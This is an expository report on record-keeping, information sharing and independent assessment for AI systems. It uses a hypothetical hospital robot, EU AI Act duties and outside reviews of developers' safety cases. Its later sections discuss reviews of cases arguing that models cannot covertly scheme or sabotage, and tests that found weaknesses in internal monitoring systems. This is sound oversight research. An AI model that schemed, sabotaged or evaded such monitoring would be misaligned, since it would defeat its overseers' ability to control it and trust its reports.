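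The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the technical file for 10 years after they put the system on the market or into service. Providers and deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. Under the EU's medical device rules, the 10-year period begins when the manufacturer sells the last device of that type, and the period is 15 years for implants.

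These minimum periods may be too short for the people who need the records. A hospital that runs a robot for 12 years will still want the robot's test results in year 11. When new evidence replaces an old record, the team should mark the old one as superseded and keep it. An investigator looking into an error from last spring needs the evidence people relied on at the time.

A stored file is useful only if someone can still open it. To repeat a test from eight years ago, an engineer needs the old model, the software that ran it and perhaps the same kind of processor. To check an old signature, they need the public key and a reason to believe the key was valid when the signature was made. The supplier may have gone out of business by then, so the hospital should hold its own copies or have an independent company hold them. Trying to rerun one old test each year would show whether the archive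 still works.

The recordings of 30,000 visits make it possible to test a new model quickly, but they show patients in their beds. To protect privacy, the hospital may have to delete them or restrict them to a few people. If it deletes any, it should record what is missing and who approved the deletion. Replacing patient identifiers with hashes is weak protection. For example, a ten-digit patient number has only ten billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds to find a match.

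Access rules need the same care. Kotevska and colleagues warn that an audit log used to prove compliance to a reviewer can leak information if someone copies it into a general analytics system. An assessor may need to see records of individual visits, while a nurse may need only the robot's current limits and known faults.

Six months is a short time to keep the logs in particular. If a doctor notices at a patient's annual check-up that one blood-pressure reading looks wrong, the hospital may still have the test report, the model and the signed approval, but not the log showing whose bed the robot was beside.

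## Passing information between developers and operators

If the robot's log has survived, it is probably on the hospital's computers, but the engineers who could explain it work for the supplier. The supplier can list the situations it never tested, and the hospital knows that two patients on the ward share a surname and that the robot went to the wrong bed last Thursday. Neither has much reason to record this for the other unless someone asks.

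*Information Flow* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes how developers and operators each lack information the other has. An employer that screens job applicants with AI needs to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. They may differ if the developer trained the system on existing employees, who had already been through a selection process. The developer of an image generator can't do much about deepfakes unless it learns how people adapted the generator and what harm resulted.

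Information gaps can arise long before anyone installs a system. In one of MITRE's pilots, Robbins and colleagues traced some of the problems to the design stage, when the developers had not properly captured what specialists in the field knew. This limited the validity of the system's outputs.

Rare errors are a good reason to send information back. In a hypothetical example, a fault in the robot misfiles one measurement in 100,000, and each hospital takes 500 measurements a day. One hospital would see the error about every 200 days and could easily blame it on a tired nurse. If 40 hospitals report their cases, the supplier learns of one every five days on average and can look for what the cases have in common.

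### What each side has to tell the other

NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) wants developers to pass on the intended uses, and the organisations using the system to report refinements and actual effects. For the robot, that means somewhat more. The supplier should tell the hospital:

- the scope of use, including places where nobody has tested the robot;
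- the assumptions behind the test results, such as every patient wearing the right wristband;
- the accepted residual risks, with the expected rates;
- the monitoring duties, meaning what the hospital has to count, how often, and which figure should make it stop.

The hospital should tell the supplier:

- how it actually uses the robot, with the number of measurements by ward and shift;
- local changes, including workarounds such as nurses taping a spare wristband to the bed rail;
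- complaints, even when the robot did what its designers intended;
- errors, including those that a nurse caught in time.

The supplier would probably never think of the taped wristband, which could defeat an identity check. The number of measurements is easy to forget, but every error rate needs it.

Developers have to send some of this information without being asked, because a hospital can't ask about a fault it has never heard of. Schnurr (2026) calls this "push" in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a study for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. "Pull" means answering a request, and suits questions that depend on the setting, such as whether the camera works under a new type of lamp. Schnurr and NTIA both recommend using both.

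### A communication protocol for the robot

A communication protocol specifies who sends each item, to whom and by when, and what happens if nobody answers. The entries below are invented. The supplier makes the robot, and the model developer is another company whose language model turns nurses' requests into scheduled visits.

| Triggering event | Sender | Receiver | Content | Deadline | Channel | Acknowledgement | If no reply comes |
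|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier plans a software update | Supplier's release manager | Hospital's head of device testing | Old and new baseline codes; what changes; which evidence lapses | 30 days before installation | Shared change register, with an email alert | Written acceptance or refusal within 10 working days | The robot keeps the old version |
| Staff confirm a measurement in the wrong patient's file | Nurse in charge | Supplier's safety desk; copy to head of device testing | Time, ward, baseline code, log extract, any harm | One hour | Telephone, then a secure portal | Case number during the call; first assessment within 24 hours | The robot stays out of service, and the hospital calls the supplier's safety director |
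| A ward changes its layout, lighting or type of patient | Ward manager | Head of device testing, who tells the supplier | What changes, when, and a new floor plan | 14 days before the change | Form in the change register | List of affected evidence within 5 working days | The robot stays out of the changed area |
| The model developer plans to replace the language model | Model developer's support team | Supplier's release manager | New version identifier, known differences, end date of the old version | 90 days before the old version ends | Email to an address that several people read | Reply from a named engineer within 5 working days | The developer telephones a second contact |
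| A month ends | Head of device testing | Supplier's safety desk | Measurements by ward and shift; errors, complaints and workarounds, or "none" | Fifth working day | Secure portal | An engineer's comments within 10 working days | The hospital telephones the safety desk's manager |

The last column needs the most care, because if the protocol treated silence as consent, an update would be approved whenever an email went unread. The first three rows therefore leave the robot in a state that the hospital can maintain on its own. When staff confirm that an entry is wrong, they take the robot out of service immediately, because the record supporting its identity checks lapses at that point.

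An automatic receipt proves only that a computer received the message. It is better to require a reply that the receiver can write only after reading the message, such as a list of the evidence it affects.

The operator should send a report every month so that the supplier can notice when one is missing. If a report doesn't arrive, the supplier should telephone the operator and record the month as missing data, not as a month without errors. Regular reports also help both sides find dead mailboxes before they need them in an emergency.

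The 30-day notice would dangerously delay an urgent security fix. A real protocol would need another row for such fixes, perhaps with a shorter test on one robot while the others stay off the network.

The table uses job titles because the names of roles are unreliable. Robbins and colleagues found that the parties in their pilots used different terminology and had different priorities, and they consider it critical to agree on what terms mean. They don't give examples, but other publications contain many. A 2023 guide by the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, notes that a deployer is "sometimes also called a provider", a passage NTIA quotes. EU law distinguishes the two and treats the deployer as the one that uses the system. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it also counts deployers among "operators", a term that covers other companies too. If a contract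 required "the provider" to report errors within an hour, the developer and the deployer could each reasonably wait for the other to do it.

A glossary helps if it uses the companies' names. The parties should also agree on whether "error" includes a wrong entry that a nurse corrected before anyone else saw it, since nurses and engineers may well disagree.

### Assumptions that the buyer has to confirm

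Car manufacturers have long bought parts from suppliers who don't know which car the parts will go into. ISO 26262, the industry's standard on the safety of electrical and electronic systems, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". For example, the supplier of a brake-control chip first writes down its assumptions about the car, which might include that a separate circuit will put the brakes into a safe state if the chip stops responding. The supplier derives safety requirements from these assumptions, designs and tests the chip to meet them, and delivers it with a manual that lists the assumptions.

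The integrator, the company that builds the part into a complete product, then has to check every assumption against the real car. If one is false, the integrator can change the car, ask for a different chip, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

In logical terms, the supplier supports only a conditional claim:

(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) → C

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions and C is the claim that the chip is safe enough. The integrator must establish the assumptions before relying on C. If it skips one, even flawless evidence from the supplier may not apply to this car.

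The robot's supplier is also an integrator, because it builds another company's language model into its product. It could apply the same method, as in this invented example.

| Assumption about the language model's use | How the robot's supplier checks it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse confirms each visit before it enters the schedule | Inspects the software and watches it in use | True |
| The model can add visits but can't delete them | Inspects the model's permissions | True |
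| Nurses make their requests in English | Reads a week of requests | False for 6% of requests |
| The requests resemble those in the developer's tests | Asks for the test requests | Unknown, because the developer keeps them secret |

An engineer can check the first two by inspecting the product, as with the chip manufacturer's assumption. Checking the third requires a sample of real use, and the supplier now has to test the other languages or block them. The fourth is the most troublesome. The developer's test results are relevant to the ward only if it holds, and the supplier might struggle to check it even with the test requests, because nobody has a good measure of whether two sets of sentences are similar enough.

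General-purpose models also differ from chips in ways that a manual cannot fix. A chip manufacturer can assume that its chip will control brakes and derive requirements from that. The developer of a model for medicine, law and video games cannot assume a single use, and a list of assumptions covering all three would be too vague to check. Robbins and colleagues similarly observe that people may already understand a general-purpose model's general risks well without understanding its risks in a particular mission. The chip in a car also stays the same after the supplier tests it, whereas the developer of a hosted model can replace the model overnight.

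The automotive method therefore works much better for the system around the model than for the model. The robot's supplier can write its own list of assumptions and design the system so that as many of them as possible are true. For example, if the scheduling software rejects every deletion the model requests, nobody has to rely on the developer's opinion of how often the model would request one.

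### What EU law requires between the parties

Under the AI Act, the robot's supplier would be the provider and the hospital the deployer. The company behind the language model would be the provider of a general-purpose model. Four provisions set out most of their obligations to each other.

| Provision | Who informs whom | Content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | Instructions for use, including limits and known risks | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
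| Article 25(4) | Component supplier informs provider | Information, technical access and help, set out in a written agreement | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployer informs provider | Results of monitoring, risks, serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 53(1)(b) | General-purpose model's provider informs companies building on it | The model's capabilities and limits | 2 August 2025 |

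The first three duties apply only to high-risk systems and start on two dates, split in the same way as for the technical file. As of December 2026, only the Article 53 duty is in force, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment that set the later dates, makes two further exceptions that could matter to the hospital. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit parts of Articles 13 and 25 for products covered by other safety laws that protect people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

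The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe changes planned in advance, human oversight, maintenance, and how to interpret the logs. This covers most of what the hospital needs, but the Article doesn't expressly require the assumptions behind the tests, and it requires results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

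The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so vague instructions could lead to vague monitoring. If the hospital has reason to think that the robot may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the supplier and then to the authorities. If it can't reach the supplier, it takes on the supplier's duty to report. The Article doesn't mention rearranged beds or errors that a nurse caught in time, so the protocol has to cover those.

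Article 25(4) covers companies further up the value chain. The European Commission's *Article 25* shows that the July amendment added "AI model" to the list of supplied items that need a written agreement. The amendment also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The news service MLex had reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that negotiators wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models.

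Another part of Article 25 applies when someone turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. For example, a hospital that started using a general office assistant for emergency triage could become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could be enough to remove this obligation, and the hospital would then have a provider's duties without this information.

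The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts a model's provider from documenting it for companies that build on it if the licence is free and open, the weights, architecture and usage information are public, and the model poses no systemic risk. Article 25(4) exempts other open-source components from the written agreement, but not general-purpose models. So a robot manufacturer that downloads an open model apparently needs an agreement with a developer that owes it no documentation under Article 53 and may not know the manufacturer exists.

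Companies can now complain to the European Commission if their model supplier does not comply with Article 53 of the EU AI Act. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), dated 31 July, accepts reasoned complaints in any official EU language. Complainants must identify themselves, and a small company that depends on its supplier may hesitate to do so even though the Commission promises confidentiality. The channel does not cover breaches of Article 25(4).

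### Supply chains that don't fit the Act's roles

Schnurr questions whether Article 25(4) can work in a long supply chain. A company might build a high-risk system on an assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot, which uses a model from OpenAI. The company has a contract with Microsoft but perhaps none with OpenAI. Renting the model through a cloud service and adapting it with purchased data adds more suppliers, and the cloud service may hold logs the company can't see.

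Passing information is harder still for AI agents, which choose and use other software as they work. An agent that assesses job applicants might consult a search engine. The search company doesn't know that its results are influencing a hiring decision, and the search happens too quickly for anyone to sign an agreement first. An agent may also combine several models that behave differently together than they do alone, so full documentation of each model wouldn't describe the agent as a whole.

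Read literally, Article 25(4) suggests that the provider of a high-risk system needs a separate agreement with every supplier. Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts instead. The robot's supplier would ask only the companies it deals with directly, and each of those would ask its own suppliers. This seems to be the only workable arrangement when the companies in a chain can't all identify each other, but it is slow. If each of three companies may take five working days to pass on a warning, the hospital could hear about it three weeks late. Urgent warnings need a shorter time limit that covers the whole chain.

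Companies between the developer and the operator have their own difficulty. The law firm A&O Shearman asks in its guide *AI and accountability* whether contracts address this "squeezed middle". For instance, the robot's supplier can safely promise the hospital 30 days' notice of any change only if the model developer has promised the supplier at least as much, or if the robot can run without the model.

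Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could avoid it by ruling out high-risk use in their terms, unless they marketed their product for such uses or knowingly accepted them. Requests would have to relate to a specific legal duty, and a provider could ask for more information about components that affect the risk more. For example, the robot's supplier could ask a great deal about the patient-recognition model but very little about the service that sets the clock.

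The argument for these limits is that companies may stop selling to hospitals if they fear unlimited requests, and that rules meant for high-risk systems could spread to ordinary web services. This argument is reasonable for the search engine but less convincing for the developer of a large model, which could add a standard sentence to its terms and leave thousands of customers to work out the risks alone. Schnurr expects customers to favour suppliers who help them comply, but concedes that unequal bargaining power and secrecy limit what contracts can achieve.

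CERRE's members include regulators and companies, and its series of studies received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions, however. The study appeared before the July amendment took effect. The final text names AI models and still gives suppliers no right to opt out of Article 25(4), so Schnurr's narrower reading remains a proposal.

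### What buyers can demand by contract

Since most of the EU duties have yet to start, a hospital that buys a robot now has to get the information it needs through the contract. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, guidance on responsible AI (RAI) for US defence buyers, is a useful source of clauses. It advises buyers to check that their requirements cover documentation, usage rights, access to data and access for auditing the model. It also warns against proprietary data formats, which can tie a buyer to one vendor. For the hospital, avoiding them means being able to read the robot's logs without the supplier's software.

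Another question in the guidance is whether the buyer and the supplier have agreed who is responsible if something goes wrong, "depending on the scenario". Agreeing on this is much easier before an accident. The contract could make the supplier responsible for a faulty update and the hospital responsible for using the robot on a ward outside its scope. Responsibility is harder to assign when neither side checked an assumption that turns out to be false, so the contract should name someone to check each assumption.

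The guidance also calls for both sides to budget for updating model cards and test records, monitoring, retraining, user training, audits and the system's eventual retirement. A supplier that has promised 12 years of free document updates will be tempted to stop producing them. If the hospital instead pays for the updates separately each year, and only on delivery, it can withhold payment when they don't arrive.

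These are questions for buyers to consider, and someone still has to turn them into enforceable terms. The US military can also insist on conditions that a single hospital can't. Hospitals could gain bargaining power by buying jointly. The AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office publish free model terms for contracts between high-risk providers and their suppliers, and a hospital could adapt those for its contract with the robot's supplier.

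### Secrets, security and blame

Suppliers have several reasons for withholding information. Source code and model weights may be trade secrets, and Schnurr notes that even performance figures can help a competitor. In comments to NTIA, the International Center for Law & Economics warned that disclosure duties could discourage companies by exposing their know-how. The law firm DLA Piper argued that a more transparent model is easier for bad actors to manipulate.

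Article 25 of the AI Act says that two of its paragraphs leave trade secrets protected, but paragraph 4, on written agreements, isn't one of them. Schnurr relies on the Act's explanatory preamble for protection under paragraph 4. The parties would benefit from settling the point in the agreement itself.

Much of what the hospital needs is not very secret. A supplier can reveal that the robot makes more mistakes in dim light without revealing any code. Security flaws are a better reason for caution, because if the supplier tells 40 hospitals how to fool the robot, the method will probably leak. It could instead tell all of them at the same time to check names by hand, and withhold the technical details until it has fixed the flaw.

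Schnurr proposes that suppliers share information in different ways depending on how sensitive it is. They would publish general facts, such as a component's purpose and version, and share test methods and performance figures with individual customers under confidentiality agreements. A regulator or a trusted third party could examine and vouch for the most sensitive material. Suppliers and customers can arrange for a third party by contract, but Schnurr thinks that sending information to a regulator instead of the customer would need official guidance, because the Act makes the supplier answerable to the customer.

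A trusted third party could confirm, for example, that no test patient also appeared in the training data, without showing anyone the patient lists. This works for yes-or-no questions, but less well when the hospital has to judge whether the test patients resembled its own, because the third party isn't familiar with the hospital's ward.

Hospitals also have reasons to withhold information. An error report can identify a patient, so the hospital should remove names from the log extract before sending it. The report can also show that a nurse ignored the instructions, which gives the hospital an incentive to report less.

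People disagree about whether developers or the organisations that deploy AI should be accountable for harm. NTIA heard good arguments for holding developers accountable, since they make the early decisions and know most about the model. It heard equally good arguments for holding deployers accountable, since AI's effects depend heavily on where and how they use it. It concluded that both should be accountable according to their roles. Directive 2024/2853, the EU's revised product liability law, similarly allows an injured person to recover the full amount from any of the companies liable for the same damage.

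Shared liability gives each company a reason to want the other's information, but it can also distort what they send. A supplier worried about lawsuits may list every possible danger so it can later say it warned the hospital. Nurses won't read 200 pages of warnings, so they could miss the one about dim light. The hospital could refuse any warning that doesn't tell staff what to do differently.

The contract can state that reporting a mistake is not an admission of fault, and that neither company will use the other's reports against it except in cases of concealment. This should make staff more willing to report. The clause won't bind an injured patient, who never signed the contract.

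## What outside assessors need to see

An outside assessor, who judges a system without having built it, often has to start from whatever the developer chose to publish. In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* described how far six reviewers got this way with Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

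Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, for a combined total of roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had little other contact with the company.

### A safety case read from outside

The reviewers spent much of their time trying to work out what the case was about.

| Missing information | What the reviewers couldn't tell | What they want developers to supply |
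|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether DeepMind used the case to approve deployment or wrote it as research | The decision that the case supports |
| System boundary | Whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails | A description of the whole system, including monitors and human roles |
| Deployment setting | Which employees would use the model, for what, and under whose supervision | User groups, permitted tasks, access to tools and networks, and who can intervene |
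| Severe harm | How bad an outcome had to be before the claim covered it | A full definition, with reasons for drawing the line there |
| Period of validity | When the case would lapse | An end date, and the changes that would invalidate the case sooner |
| Hazard analysis | Whether DeepMind had done one | A hazard log, targets for reducing risk, a test plan and an assessment of residual risk |

Some of these gaps matter a lot. For example, "internal deployment" could mean deployment to a small research group or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. Evidence that is adequate for the small group might be far from adequate for the whole company.

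In other work, DeepMind had defined severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide which harms qualify. The reviewers needed a more definite threshold, so they set their own at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. This let them continue, but they and DeepMind may have been judging different claims.

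The period of validity is hard to set for this case. DeepMind assumes in its model card that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will too. But developers are trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relies on, because those abilities also make the model more useful. The reviewers therefore want the case to specify which observations would make it invalid.

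The reviewers didn't have DeepMind's hazard analysis or system description, so they wrote their own. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before spending more time on it. But they don't consider all of this work wasted. They recommend that reviewers do some of their own analysis before reading the developer's, so that they don't miss the same things.

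DeepMind deserves credit for publishing a case that outsiders could criticise in this much detail. If it had published only a table of scores, nobody could have noticed that the system boundary was missing. The reviewers found the case unusually explicit about the structure of its argument, its dependence on tests and some of the doubts that might defeat it. They also praised DeepMind for releasing the tests.

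There are also reasons to discount some of the criticism. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which DeepMind may never have meant it to support. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the Assurance 2.0 method they applied, and some of their objections are that the case doesn't follow that method's rules for laying out an argument. Those objections matter less than the missing definitions. The reviewers also acknowledge that an analysis absent from the paper may still exist inside the company, but they had no way to find out.

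They found that the published tests moderately support narrow claims about how the model did on those tasks, and only weakly support the broader claims about the deployed model. To judge whether test results support such broader claims, they want the full test design, including the prompts and tools, the pass thresholds and how the developer chose them, the exact versions, and the reason for thinking the results carry over to real use. They also ask developers to point out the weakest parts of their own argument.

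If a developer has to withhold evidence, the reviewers want the developer to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted assessors. Entering "unknown" in a parts list follows the same principle of disclosing gaps.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has had much better access to the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Several more reviews followed in 2026, on varying terms.

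METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) concerns the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would take harmful actions on its own. METR received the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and the two teams talked in a shared chat channel. Anthropic received METR's draft on 25 February and sent back a revised report on 3 March, after which METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The DeepMind reviewers had no such exchange.

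Some of what METR learned through private correspondence with Anthropic was mundane. Anthropic had used a program to scan its training environments for any that rewarded power-seeking. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that people had then done a basic check of these by hand. METR reduced the severity of one objection after this exchange. An outsider with only the published report would have had to keep the objection or guess at the answer.

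Anthropic withheld five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR judged these redactions on their scope, the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement. It concluded that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without helping the public understand the risk much better, although Anthropic could probably release part of one.

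METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An assessor who has to decide before release doesn't have that reassurance, so would need better documents.

The review published in May shows even more clearly why an assessor needs the material behind a summary. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of them at first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

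According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of those five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no". METR knew this only because Anthropic disclosed it in correspondence. METR had also read the questionnaire, in which the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen such answers would give little reassurance, because every respondent could have put the chance at 49%.

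METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and the months of public use. It thought it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. So the conclusion was probably right, but the record was inadequate. An assessor who asks only whether the system is safe can easily miss this.

Access did not improve steadily. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight", Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, as it could have vetoed the reviews in March and May, but it made no redactions to this one. The public version of the internal report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), supplies some of what the DeepMind reviewers asked for, since it breaks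 the misalignment argument into eight numbered claims and has a section on limitations.

Anthropic had changed the arrangement by the time that review appeared. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six people received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto their published risk analysis.

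The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR was free to publish this disagreement with Anthropic on an important question.

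METR was much less free to publish its reasons. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

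Readers can follow most of METR's reasoning in the March review well enough to disagree with it, but they have to take more of the November review on trust, even though METR had seen far more for it. The reviews cover different subjects, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that greater access for assessors can coincide with less openness to the public.

### Asking people as well as reading files

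METR made its discovery about the survey by asking a question rather than reading a file. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) makes such questions a formal part of the assessment. It borrows a distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements and an assurance engagement also examines the processes that produced them. For the hospital robot, an auditor might check the record of supervised visits. An assurance assessor would also ask the nurses how they had confirmed each patient's identity, and might learn that they had read the same wristband as the robot.

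The prototype has four parts:

- A responsibility matrix shows who is involved at each stage of the system's life, and how closely.
- An interview protocol has questions for each of those people, to find out whether they did what they were responsible for.
- A maturity matrix is a rubric that compares both the process and its results with good practice at each stage.
- A report template sets out the findings and recommends improvements.

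The interviews cover leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and the communities the system affects. Many of these people don't work for the developer, so a contract that gives an assessor access only to the developer's files would rule out much of the method.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two working systems: a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is sound, comprehensive, usable in quite different organisations, and able to find problems specific to each system. They also learned from the trials that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of the assessment within a project matters.

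This is decent evidence that a team can carry out the process, but weaker evidence that the process works better than the alternatives, because the researchers applied their own method and the experts judged mainly how useful it seemed. Nobody gave the same systems to a second team with an ordinary checklist. Kim and colleagues also assume, without trying to show it, that a better process leads to a better system. They say testing this would take long studies across many fields.

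### Four levels of access

"Independent assessment" can describe anything from reading a web page to weeks of testing. It helps to distinguish four levels.

| Level | What the assessor gets | Claims the assessor can check | Claims still out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | A model card, or a published safety case or risk report | Whether the terms have definitions, and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence as described | Whether the description is accurate; whether there were failed tests |
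| Confidential file | Full test reports, hazard logs, internal reviews, answers to questions | Whether the summary matches the results; whether the results apply to the version in use | Whether the file is complete; whether staff do what it says |
| Supervised inspection | Interviews, logs and a view of the working system, with the developer's staff present | Whether a sample of records matches the logs; whether a control exists and people use it | What happens when nobody is visiting; how the system behaves in untried conditions |
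| Direct testing | The system itself, to test as the assessor chooses | Whether the results repeat; how the system copes with new conditions | Very rare errors; why the developer accepted a risk |

A hypothetical claim is that the robot files at most 1 measurement in 10,000 under the wrong patient, with 30,000 error-free visits as evidence. Anyone can check the arithmetic if a public summary gives those two numbers, but the assessor needs the confidential file to discover, for example, that hardly any of the visits took place at night.

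During a supervised inspection, the assessor could pick 60 of the visits at random and compare the recordings with the results on file. If 5% of the results were false, the sample would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), so this small check would usually detect widespread misreporting. But if only three of the 30,000 results were false, which would be enough to invalidate the claim, the same sample would miss all three more than 99% of the time.

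Direct testing has the same difficulty with rare errors. At 500 visits a day, a week of testing gives 3,500 visits. If none of them goes wrong, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 1,170, which is much weaker than what the supplier already had. The assessor would do better to test 300 visits to the isolation rooms, which the supplier never tried. That would probably reveal a failure rate of 1 in 100, but the assessor has to read the file first to find this gap in the supplier's testing.

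The levels complement each other, and direct testing can't replace the rest. No amount of testing Opus 4.6 would have revealed that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer. Conversely, METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside testers spent three weeks on the companies' internal monitoring systems and found new weaknesses. They probably would not have found them just by reading a description of the monitoring.

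METR also combined the levels in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it internal models and non-public information. Where direct access is impossible, the DeepMind reviewers would accept representative logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that people applied the safeguards in the setting the case describes.

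### Assessors without METR's access

Most assessors can't expect to work on site at the developer. In September 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance that lists limited access to information, uneven quality and a shortage of skills among the main barriers to the market. An assessor may need information about a system's training data, its model and how the company manages it. Companies hesitate to share this information because of security and commercial confidentiality. The department plans to work with a group of outside organisations to set out what information assessors need.

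An agreed list of what assessors need to see would help, because each assessor now has to negotiate access from scratch and the developer can call any request unusual. The list would not give anyone a right to the information, though. If a client refuses to show a small firm the failed tests, the firm can decline the job, but the client can then hire a less demanding firm.

Publishing finished assessments might reduce this problem. A public registry of validated safety cases would list those that an outside assessor had examined and accepted. NTIA, a US agency, made a similar recommendation in 2024 for a national registry of AI audits. A useful entry would give the claim, the system version, the assessor, the level of access, any unresolved doubts and the date on which the validation lapses. A hospital could then see whether "independently assessed" meant that the assessor had spent days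 testing the robot or only a few hours reading promotional material about it.

Later assessors could also reuse parts of the work. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that much of a safety case could in principle come from a library of standard arguments, each with conditions for its use. If several cases rely on the same argument about how to estimate rare errors, one group of specialists could examine it thoroughly, and other assessors would only need to check that its conditions hold.

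People may copy an argument from the registry and ignore its conditions. A flaw in a popular entry would also spread to every case that used it, so the registry would need to link each entry to the cases that depend on it. It should also list rejected and withdrawn cases as well as accepted ones. Otherwise, a developer could try one assessor after another until one accepted its case, and the registry would show only that final assessment.

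### The argument for wider disclosure

The case for making developers disclose more rests on five premises:

1. People outside the company bear much of the risk from its AI systems.
2. They should not have to rely on the company's own word that the risk is acceptable.
3. Outside reviewers find mistakes that the company has missed.
4. Reviewers can find those mistakes only if they see the claims, the evidence and its limits.
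5. The benefits of disclosure are greater than the harm it does.

Few people dispute that outsiders bear some of the risk. Even if everyone at the company is honest, confirmation bias and the commercial pressure to release products are reasons to worry about relying on its word. Anthropic's miscounted answer looks like an ordinary case of reading an ambiguous reply in the convenient way.

There is good evidence that reviewers find mistakes in documents, but much less that they find wrong decisions. METR's objections led Anthropic to revise its reports, and the DeepMind reviewers found serious gaps in the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But METR still agreed in March, May and November that the risk was low, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been public for about a year when its safety case was reviewed. The closest to evidence of a wrong decision is METR's view that Anthropic's models may already have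 crossed a warning threshold, because crossing one is supposed to change what a company does. Better documents may still lead to better decisions later, but these reviews don't demonstrate it.

The DeepMind review offers mixed evidence on whether reviewers need to see more than public documents. Six people working from public documents raised many serious objections, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had never done a given analysis or had done it without publishing it, and a decision-maker would want to know which.

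Most of the disagreement is about the cost of disclosure, and here it matters a great deal who receives the information.

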